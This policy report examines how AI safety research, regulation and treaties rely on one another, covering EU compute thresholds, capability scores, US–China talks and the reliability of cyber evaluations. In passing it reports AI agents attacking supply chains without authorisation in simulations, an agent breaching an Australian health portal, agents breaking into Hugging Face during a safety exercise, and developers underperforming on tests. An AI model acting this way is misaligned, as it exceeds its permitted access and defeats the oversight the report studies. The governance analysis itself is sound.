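# How AI safety research, regulation and international treaties depend on one another

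## What research, regulation and treaties each do, and what each lacks alone

Safety research, domestic regulation and international treaties all aim to limit the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Safety research is technical work on measuring, reducing and checking the risks of AI systems, done in companies, universities and government institutes. Domestic regulation means binding rules that a country, a US state or the European Union places on those who develop or deploy AI. A treaty is a binding agreement between countries. Much of the concern in all three is about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

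Research, regulation and treaties each depend on the other two. Researchers can show that a model is dangerous but have no power to keep it off the market. Legislators have that power but cannot use it sensibly without some way to tell dangerous models from harmless ones. Diplomats can agree on limits, but treaties bind governments, and companies train most frontier models.

### A test, a law and a dialogue

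An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran demanding evaluations of its GPT-6 Astra model before releasing it in September 2026. Under its Preparedness Framework, a company policy, OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Early results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule this out. Experts tested Astra on a browser and an operating system whose makers had hardened them against attack. When the browser opened a single file, Astra broke out of the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control. OpenAI concluded from this evidence that Astra met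 the Critical definition.

Outside testers also saw a jump in capability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the testing, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined Astra's tendencies rather than its capabilities. It found that, in simulations, Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than previous OpenAI models had.

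OpenAI responded by isolating the model more strictly, encrypting saved copies of it and monitoring everything it does. But the company had written the definition, judged whether its own model met it and chosen the safeguards. A rival with a looser definition could release an equally capable model, and Astra's test results would not give anyone the authority to stop the release.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, provides that kind of authority. It sets a threshold for general-purpose models based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act requires evaluation by standardised protocols and tools that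 reflect the state of the art, but it does not contain those protocols. Where researchers have produced no good test for a danger, the developer must still test for it, but the developer and the regulator have little basis for deciding what would satisfy that duty.

Agreements between states are the least developed of the three, and the most prominent current example falls short of a treaty. In September 2026 the US and Chinese presidents agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's promise of a first meeting by November. The leaders met in Shenzhen that month, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the US Treasury secretary's account of what came of it: humans should always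 have a part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Verification means establishing whether another party is keeping to agreed rules. It requires a checkable claim, which is a statement precise enough for evidence to confirm or refute. "A human takes part in every major military decision" is not yet precise enough. An inspector would have to know which decisions count as major, and whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within two seconds has taken part. Even if those points were settled,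 each government would need evidence from inside its rival's command system.

### Six flows between the three

An input is something one of these activities needs from another to do its work. Each of the three can supply inputs to the other two, so inputs can flow in six directions.

| Direction | Input | Usual supplier | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research to regulation | Definitions, thresholds and tests that a regulator can apply | Company laboratories, universities, government testing institutes | Duties stay vague, or companies meet the wording of a rule and miss its purpose |
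| Regulation to research | Access to models, data and incident reports; demand for better tests | Legislatures and regulators | Researchers study only what companies choose to show them |
| Research to treaties | Methods for checking another state's claims without exposing its secrets | Specialists in cryptography, hardware and computer security | Each state has only the other's word |
| Treaties to research | A mandate to build checking tools; exchange of data and testing methods | Governments that are party to the agreement, and any joint body they create | Each country tests in its own way, and verification tools have no user |
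| Regulation to treaties | Legal duties on companies, and the information those duties bring in | Legislatures and regulators of each party | A government promises conduct that it can neither compel nor observe |
| Treaties to regulation | Assurance that foreign competitors face similar limits; shared definitions | The negotiating governments | Lawmakers hold back for fear of handing rivals an advantage |

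American controls on chip exports illustrate how a poor technical definition can weaken regulation. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of high-end chips to China, identifying the chips by their specifications. Nvidia's A800 stayed within the limits but could still perform complex AI tasks, and it sold very well in China until the government revised the rules a year later. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) cites this as a case where limits in the technical specifications arguably left a loophole. Officials had enough legal power but lacked a technical definition that tracked how useful a chip was for AI.

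Safety research can suddenly lose the information that regulation provides. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most compute-intensive models to give the federal government the results of all their red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. President Trump ended this requirement when he revoked the order in January 2025.

Research and regulation can also hold each other up. Outside researchers often have only "black-box" access to a commercial model. They can send it questions and read its answers, but can't see its internal workings. Reuel and colleagues cite an argument by Casper and co-authors that such evaluations can "produce misleading results". Deeper access would allow better tests, but developers worry about theft and misuse of their models. Legislators would have a stronger case for requiring access despite those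 worries if good tests already existed, but developing good tests depends on that access.

The US–China incident channel depends on domestic law. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, says both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other. Without the reporting systems, a hotline could go unused in a real emergency because the company involved had not told its government.

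Treaties can help regulation mainly by reassuring governments that their rivals will accept limits too. AsiaOne reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, in the same interview in which he welcomed the Shenzhen understanding. A government that thinks this way will weigh any limit on its own companies against the lead it might lose, and a credible agreement would weaken that objection. Regulation does not always need this reassurance, however, since the European Union passed its AI Act without any promise that the United States or China would follow.

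The link from treaties to research is currently the weakest. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The article also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If he is right, tools for checking compliance with such a treaty will be built for an agreement that does not exist. That gives companies a reason not to work on them, but it may give governments a reason to fund the work, since negotiators can hardly offer a limit that nobody knows how to check.

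### The technical tools that governance needs

Reuel, Bucknall and their co-authors give the most systematic description of what research contributes to regulation and treaties. They call the field technical AI governance, meaning technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. This work can identify where a rule is needed, inform the choice between possible rules, and provide the means to enforce or comply with one. Their definition leaves out work that directly makes AI systems safer, but this report counts both as safety research.

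The taxonomy has two dimensions. One lists what governance can act on: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. The other lists six capacities that people need in order to act.

- Assessment is the ability to evaluate AI systems, including their wider effects on society. For some targets, Reuel and colleagues call it "more an art than a science".
- Access means that outsiders can interact with a system, including its internals where necessary, and obtain relevant data without unacceptable costs to privacy.
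- Verification is the ability to check claims about how a developer built a system, how it behaves and how safe it is.
- Security protects the parts of a system against theft, tampering and unauthorised use.
- Operationalisation turns principles and legal requirements into concrete procedures and technical standards.
- Ecosystem monitoring follows how AI development and its effects are changing, so that decision-makers can see problems coming.

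The difference between assessment and verification matters to anyone drafting a rule. For a regulator interested in a model's training data, assessment means finding out what the data contained, while verification means confirming or refuting a developer's claim that it trained the model on a dataset it has handed over. Inspecting that dataset, however thoroughly, does not establish that the claim is true, because the developer may have trained the model on a different one. The literature calls the party making the claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier.

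Reuel and colleagues write that the tools needed to carry out governance proposals are "often lacking", which leaves it uncertain how anyone will implement the policies. Legislators can require watermarking, for example, whether or not a reliable method exists. A watermark is a signal in AI-generated text or images that people cannot perceive but a detection program can. The EU, the White House and the G7 had all taken up the idea in policy documents, but it remained unclear whether existing methods could achieve the aims of those documents or would keep working as AI improved.

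Reuel and colleagues caution that many of the tools in their catalogue are speculative, and they do not claim that anyone can build them. Some of the aims conflict. For example, giving more people access to a model makes it harder to secure. Some of the tools could also be abused. Hardware that lets a government monitor large training runs could also let it spy on people using the same chips for legitimate purposes. Solving every problem in the catalogue would still leave political questions open, such as which countries get a say.

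The gap has also narrowed since 2024 in some areas, including offensive cyber capability. AISI now tests models on 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, covering skills such as taking software apart to see how it works and exploiting flaws in websites. It also uses simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test attacks that take many steps. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on the expert-level tasks of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. A regulator could plausibly base a duty on such measurements, though pass rates alone do not show how much damage a model could do outside the laboratory.

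### An example rule

The dependencies are easier to follow through a single rule, and the sections below apply this one: *no developer may widely deploy a frontier model before qualified testers have examined it for offensive cyber capability, and other states must be able to check that the deployed model is the one they tested.*

Cyber capability suits the purpose because tests for it exist and because the harm crosses borders. VOA reports that, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks online by itself, breached an Australian government health data portal. Australian law did not govern how OpenAI had tested that agent in the United States, and Australia's government has an interest in knowing whether anyone had tested it. The rule is deliberately narrow. It covers wide deployment but not what happens inside a company beforehand. That omission matters because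 the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 did so during a safety exercise. The rule also doesn't specify what should happen after a bad result.

Even so, it requires difficult work from all three activities. Researchers must supply a workable definition of a frontier model, a cyber test that a developer cannot easily game, and a way to show that two copies of a model are the same without handing either to a foreign government. Domestic law must require developers to submit their models and wait for the results, give testers enough access, and empower a regulator to halt a release that skips the test. An agreement between states must settle which tests count and what evidence each side must give the other, and it must get rivals to accept checks on some of their most valuable technology. All three will have trouble with what counts as the "same" model. Companies update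 their hosted models continually and often replace old versions without notice, as Reuel and colleagues observe, so a model that passed its test on Monday may not be the one users are given on Friday. Someone has to decide how large a change requires a new test, and a foreign verifier has to be able to detect that change.

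## Defining which models a rule covers

The example rule applies to frontier models, so its drafter has to say which models those are. If a statute defined them as models "at or near the highest capability available", a company could not tell whether its own model was covered, and a regulator would have to argue each case. The definition needs a quantity that a developer can calculate for itself and that rises with the danger. Legislators in the European Union and the United States settled on training compute.

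### From scaling laws to a number in a statute

The choice rests on experiments from around 2020, in which researchers trained language models that differed in size and in how much text they learned from, then measured how well each one predicted text it had not seen. The errors shrank smoothly as training compute grew, in a pattern close to a power law, where every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by roughly the same proportion. Developers use such patterns, called scaling laws, to forecast from a few small, cheap models how well an expensive one will predict text.

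Scaling laws relate the compute used to train a model to how well it predicts text. Using a compute threshold to identify dangerous models therefore also assumes that models which predict text better are better at tasks such as programming, and that greater ability at those tasks makes a model more dangerous. Both assumptions are broadly true, but the size of each effect is not known, and a model's abilities can improve unevenly while its prediction error falls smoothly. Scaling laws also don't identify a level of compute at which models become dangerous. Research could justify using compute as the measure, but legislators could not derive a specific threshold from it.

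Governments set their compute thresholds near the frontier of the day. The EU's figure, 10^25 FLOP, dates from 2023, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) ties it to what the technology could do at that time. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, set a threshold ten times higher, applying its reporting duties to models above 10^26 FLOP. In January 2025 his administration used the same figure in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules, to define "controlled models" that would face extra requirements. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the framework. California still uses the figure in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

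### What the presumption does

The EU treats its threshold as evidence that a model meets a broader definition. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Recital 111*, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the AI Act, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model above the 10^25 threshold has them.

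A legal presumption shifts the burden of proof from the Commission to the provider, the Act's term for the company that puts a model on the market. The Commission needs only the compute figure for the duties to apply, and a provider that disagrees has to make the case against. Without the presumption, the Commission would first have to test the model and show that it ranked with the best.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. Developers plan the compute for a large training run in advance, so the notice can arrive before the model exists. The provider may include arguments that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission accepts the arguments,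 the extra duties end when the provider is told of the decision. If it rejects them, the duties have applied since the model crossed the threshold, so contesting the classification does not delay them.

The Act's compute threshold stays the same while the group of "most advanced models" changes. If a company releases a model in 2028 that was trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the leading models may have used a hundred times as much. The Act would still presume, probably wrongly, that the company's model matches the most advanced ones. The company could dispute this in its notification, and the Commission would then have to examine the claim. The Commission should expect more of these claims the longer the threshold stays the same.

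Models below the threshold can still come under the Act. The European Commission can designate one on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Its criteria include capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. For AI agents, the Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A provider that objects to a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

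The Commission can also change the number without a new law. Article 51 instructs it to amend the threshold "when necessary" through delegated acts, which the Commission adopts itself and the European Parliament or the Council of member governments can block. The article does not specify whether to raise or lower the threshold. It mentions algorithmic improvements, which let a developer reach a given ability with less compute, and this is a reason to lower the threshold. It also mentions more efficient hardware, which makes large training runs cheaper, so more developers cross the threshold. A Commission that wanted to regulate only the leading developers would then raise it. Either change would fit the stated aim of reflecting the state of the art.

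So far the Commission has not changed the figure. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models appeared likely to pass the threshold within months, but that the Commission had not committed to a change. Parliament and the Council then amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus package, and the threshold in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 is still 10^25. The Commission's pages on Articles 51 and 52 list no models that it has designated for their capabilities.

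### Working out a model's compute

For most language models, a standard approximation gives the answer in one line:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments that developers split the training text into. To process one token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more per parameter.

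Some large models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. A routing step sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. The compute formula counts only the active parameters, so a very large model of this type can have a modest compute figure.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | EU line (10^25) | US line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
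| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| 400 billion | 42 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 | Above | At the line |
| 49 billion | 15 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| 49 billion | 34 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | At the line | Below |

The first row is close to a real case. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters. That puts the model above the EU threshold but below the American one.

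The formula describes a single pass through a body of text, but developers now also make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and further training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. A count of training text omits the computation used to generate those attempts. If the developer of the model with 49 billion active parameters stopped at 30 trillion tokens of text, the formula would give 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU threshold. If the model then generated 3 trillion tokens of attempts and learned from all of them, it would use two operations per parameter to generate each token and six to learn from it. This would add 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to the threshold.

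The formula also omits the computation used to generate artificial training data with another model and the extra operations needed to handle very long documents. Whether these omissions matter legally depends on the wording of the rule. Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, which on its ordinary meaning includes reinforcement learning before release. California's statute is more explicit and counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Drafters should be equally precise, because otherwise two honest engineers could report different totals for the same model, one above the threshold and one below it.

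A second counting problem arises when one company modifies another's model. The Commission's guidelines treat the modifier as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the table's first row, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold for a completely new model, so a company could modify that model extensively without the Commission considering it the provider. The rule is easy to apply and spares the many firms that make small adaptations. But it is a poor measure of whether a model has become more dangerous, because a small amount of well-chosen training can change behaviour a great deal. A 2025 study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) therefore looks at classifying modified models by how much their behaviour has changed.

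The developer reports all these figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their compute use. The letter came from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on self-declaration.

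### How many models cross the line

A regulator can use a threshold to estimate how many staff it needs, because each model above the threshold brings notifications to process, evaluations to review and perhaps a dispute over classification. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how that workload will grow. The forecast starts from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. As of April 2025, the database pointed to about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26.

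They started with the world's total computation for AI, which they assumed would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of one published projection (3.4-fold) and the historical growth in training compute (6.3-fold). They assigned 40% of this total to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one accounted for about 90% of the compute.

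| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of models that fall under the AI Act could be quite different from the number in the forecast. Some models will never reach the European market. Image and video generators may not qualify as general-purpose models, and some companies may avoid releasing models that bring extra duties. The forecast could also be too low, because Epoch's database includes only notable models and the forecast leaves out companies that modify someone else's model. Kumar and Manning also had to guess how concentrated the industry would be. When they checked their forecasting method against past years, they allowed the largest training run to take anything from 5% to 50% of a year's training compute, and that choice strongly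 affects the result.

Even with those doubts, the forecast suggests that the simplest remedy, raising the threshold, would limit the number of covered models for only a few years. If the Commission raised its threshold tenfold, the median forecast is that the rule would still cover 81 models at the end of 2028, well over twice as many as the old threshold covered in April 2025.

Kumar and Manning examine a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far, which would not become outdated as a fixed one does. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. That fits the Act's idea of "the most advanced" models much better than a fixed threshold does. But developers would find it harder to predict whether the rule applied to them, because they would need to know the size of their competitors' largest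 runs, which competitors often keep secret. A rival's announcement could also change a developer's legal position halfway through training. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the reference figure once a year and applying it only to runs that start afterwards.

### Capability that comes after training

A trained model can do better if it uses more computation on each problem, for example by reasoning longer before answering, or by trying many solutions and keeping the best. The computation a model uses when answering is called inference. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that growth in inference could break the whole approach of regulating by training compute.

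Ord starts from research suggesting that ten times more inference often improves performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. A training threshold is meant to separate the few potentially dangerous models from the harmless majority. It fails to do this if developers or users can substitute inference for pre-training, because some models below the threshold will then perform like models above it. In early 2025, Ord thought one OpenAI product might already outperform a system pre-trained on 10^26 FLOP, without having crossed that threshold itself.

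Ord names some limits to this. Extra inference helps most with long, methodical tasks and with tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Many techniques stop helping after a point, although developers keep pushing that point back. Someone also has to pay for the computation every time the model runs. These limits offer little reassurance to someone drafting a cyber rule, because finding a flaw in software is methodical work with a checkable result, and a well-funded attacker may need to succeed only once.

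How much the new computation weakens thresholds also depends on where it is used. Ord distinguishes inference during deployment from inference during training, where developers use a model's long reasoning to create better training material for its successor. A rule that defines cumulative compute broadly would count inference during training, because it happens before release, but no training threshold can count inference during deployment.

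Counting the computation used in deployment is hard because the same model might answer a simple question with very little computation and use a thousand times more on a difficult proof. A threshold that included inference would depend on how each customer used the model, so regulators would be governing uses rather than models. Ord considers adding a lower training threshold for models trained to benefit from heavy inference, but concedes that this adds complexity and makes the boundary less clear.

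Legislators have not attached duties to inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) surveyed the threshold regimes in the AI Act, Biden's executive order and the UK's emerging, non-statutory code for frontier AI, and found no such duty in any of them. Three instruments are a small sample, and Biden's order has since been revoked. The finding also needs a qualification for the EU, where the Commission may consider tools and autonomy when it designates a model below the compute threshold. But the Commission can use that power only if somebody notices the model, whereas a developer whose model crosses the threshold must come forward.

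Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this. They see compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, with the examination used to determine which are dangerous. The filter costs little to apply, spares most developers any contact with the regulator, and works before training ends, whereas a capability test requires at least a partly trained model. Using compute also avoids a circularity in the example rule. If "frontier model" meant a model with strong cyber capability, a developer would have to run the cyber test to learn whether the law required it to run that test.

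Ansari takes much the same view, that thresholds are useful for initial screening but insufficient on their own. The remaining disagreement is over how many dangerous models a threshold misses. A regulator could investigate this by testing a sample of models from just below the threshold every six months and comparing their scores with those of models above it. If the scores overlap heavily, the threshold is no longer working.

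### Capability scores, users and revenue

The EU has funded work on alternatives. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, assembled 15 outside experts to work out how to classify general-purpose models. It published their six studies in October 2025 and said that the work had informed the Commission's guidelines (Joint Research Centre, 2025). The studies give the experts' opinions and do not bind the Commission.

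The closest substitute for compute is a general capability score. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes building one from existing benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with known answers. The suggested benchmarks include MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond (difficult questions across academic subjects), the hardest level of MATH (mathematics problems), and HumanEval (programming exercises).

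Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. A statistical method called principal components analysis makes use of this. It finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models, and that combination serves as a measure of general capability. In simplified form:

*capability score = w₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + w₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …*

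The analysis supplies the weights, w₁, w₂ and so on, but it cannot supply the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues set that by comparing each model with a reference model, which the enforcement authority would choose on legal, policy and risk grounds. Choosing last year's best model as the reference would place many developers under the rule, while choosing this month's would leave only two or three. The regulator would therefore make the political decision by choosing a reference model instead of a compute figure, and the public could at least see what level of ability the regulator has in mind.

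Hobbhahn and colleagues also want a multidisciplinary group to oversee the choice of benchmarks, measures against companies that deliberately underperform, and an update every six months. Frequent updates matter because a benchmark can't distinguish between leading models once they all answer almost everything correctly. But they also burden the regulator in a way that a compute threshold does not. The Commission would have needed to make five updates in two and a half years, and it has not revised any number over a similar period.

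Seemingly technical choices can also settle the earlier question of whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. The Commission's guidelines use compute here too, with an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language, images or video. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose instead to measure ability in four areas, including comprehension and logical reasoning, and combine the results. They show that the method of combining them affects the outcome, so choosing a method means deciding whether one serious weakness should exempt a model from the law. For example, a hypothetical model might score 0.9 in three areas and 0.1 in the fourth, with a pass mark of 0.5. Its ordinary average is 0.7, so it passes. Its harmonic mean, which penalises a weak area heavily, is 0.3, so it fails.

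For the example rule, a general score has the further drawback of not measuring cyber capability. Two models could have the same score while one was much better at finding flaws in software. A specialised cyber score would solve that, but it brings back the circularity of testing a model to find out whether to test it. The law would also need to specify an accepted way of measuring, and official standards are still some time away. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

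A rule can also cover models based on their reach, which *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines as the number of people who directly interact with a model. A mediocre model with a slight political or racial bias could do real harm if hundreds of millions of people relied on it, and neither compute nor a capability score would identify it. But reach is a bad trigger for a test that has to come before wide deployment, since nobody knows in advance how many users a model will have. It is also a weak guide to cyber risk, where a few skilled attackers can matter more than millions of ordinary users.

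Revenue is a measure of the developer rather than the model. California's statute combines it with compute. Companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations have some duties, and those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million have more. Revenue is hard to dispute because accountants already audit it, and a revenue threshold keeps heavy paperwork away from universities and small firms. But revenue is almost no guide to how dangerous a model is. A start-up with billions in investment and few customers can train a model as capable as an established company's, and it would fall into the lighter tier. Revenue works well for deciding how much reporting a company can afford. It suits the example rule less well, because that rule exists to stop an untested model from reaching the public, and the damage such a model can do doesn't depend on its developer's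 revenue.

| Criterion | When the answer is available | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Misses efficient models and heavy inference; keeps catching models that have fallen behind |
| General capability score | After training | Misses a model with one dangerous speciality |
| Number of users | After release | Misses a powerful model in a few hands |
| Developer revenue | At the end of the financial year | Misses a well-funded newcomer |

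### A definition for the example rule

The weaknesses are different enough that a drafter can combine criteria. For the cyber rule, a workable definition might read: *a frontier model is a general-purpose model that its developer has trained, or plans to train, with more than 10^25 FLOP, counting all computation before release that is meant to improve its abilities; or a model that the regulator has designated because its measured cyber capability is close to that of such models.*

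The low EU figure makes sense here because releasing a dangerous model untested is worse than testing a harmless one. Testers would be overwhelmed if every model above the line needed a full examination, so the regulator should begin with a short screening test and reserve the weeks of expert work for models that come near a published reference score. This approach relies heavily on the screening test, and developers have an interest in scoring low on it.

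The definition depends on researchers, the legislature and the regulator. Researchers have to write the counting standard, so that two engineers reach the same total for a model trained with a large amount of reinforcement learning. They must also keep the reference score up to date. The legislature sets the first threshold and gives the regulator power to change it, preferably with a fixed review date, since the EU's provision for changes "when necessary" has so far led to none. The regulator needs the staff to test models that nobody is obliged to declare.

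If the threshold is too low, the regulator will see many successful objections and many screening tests that find nothing. If the threshold is too high, or compute has become a poor proxy, there will be incidents involving models that developers had not notified it about, and high scores among the models sampled from below the threshold. A regulator that looks only at the models it already covers will see only the first kind of evidence, and will tend to conclude that it should raise the threshold.

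Thresholds set elsewhere complicate the choice of number. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would be a frontier model under this definition but not in California. Governments could keep different domestic thresholds if an agreement between them fixed a common one for the models it covered, but they would need to count training compute the same way. If one country included reinforcement learning and another left it out, one could truthfully report a model as below the shared limit while the other truthfully reported it as above, and neither could use the other's figure.

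## Making tests reliable enough to carry legal consequences

The definition in the example rule determines which models are tested, but the rule also needs a test whose result can justify stopping a release. A company whose release is stopped because of a score will challenge that score. Its lawyers will ask whether the test measured the ability named in the law, and whether the same model would get the same score the next day or in another laboratory. They will also ask how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, who told them to try that hard, and whether the model did anything that made the result unreliable.

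Researchers can publish a doubtful result and explain their doubts, but a regulator has to use the result to make a yes-or-no decision. A doubt that takes up one paragraph of a research paper may therefore determine the regulator's decision.

### Measuring the ability that the law names

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reports its tests of Anthropic's model. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model had to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. A longer exercise, *The Last Ones*, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to finish the exercise, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

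Suppose a law restricted any model that "can take over a corporate network". Mythos took over a simulated one in a test, but the network had no defenders and few of the usual defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already has access. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns well-defended systems, so this test could not establish whether a model meets it.

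A failed test can mislead in the same way. Mythos did not complete *Cooling Tower*, a second simulation, which involves industrial control equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the equipment, so its failure is hardly evidence that it would be bad at attacking a factory.

Tests can also contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of programming problems with automatic checks that decide whether a model's solution works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had checks that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved everything correctly could have scored as low as 84%, even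 if all the other checks were sound. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and a model that remembered the expected answer could pass a faulty check. A legal limit set at a score of 90% might therefore have applied to a model that remembered the answers but not to one that was better at programming.

Tests are better for some dangers than for others. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another of the Joint Research Centre's expert studies, Vanschoren (2025) calls cybersecurity benchmarks "quite mature" but says tests for harmful manipulation are at an early stage. He adds that many safety benchmarks contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. If a legislature imposes the same testing duty for every danger, some of the results will be much more trustworthy than others.

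### What ten runs can prove

An AI model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so testers repeat each test. The UK institute later received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed *The Last Ones* in 6 of 10 attempts.

If a law applied to models that succeed more than half the time, these results would not prove which side of the limit either checkpoint was on, even though the earlier one scored below it and the newer one above. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the usual 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates compatible with the data, is 6.7% to 65.2%. At a true rate of 6.7%, ten runs would give three or more successes only 2.5% of the time. At 65.2%, they would give three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

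| Model | Successes in 10 runs | 95% interval for the true rate | Is the rate above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 | 7–65% | Unsettled |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 | 26–88% | Unsettled |

The results do not even show that the newer checkpoint is better at this task. If the two were equally good, chance would split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint is probably better, because it also completed *Cooling Tower* in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. But a regulator with results only from *The Last Ones* could not defend that conclusion.

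Ten runs can show that a model's success rate is above 50% only if nine or ten succeed, or below 50% only if at most one does. If the true success rate is 60%, testers would typically need about 110 runs to show that it is above 50%. Each run on this network can use up to 100 million tokens, so precise estimates take a lot of compute.

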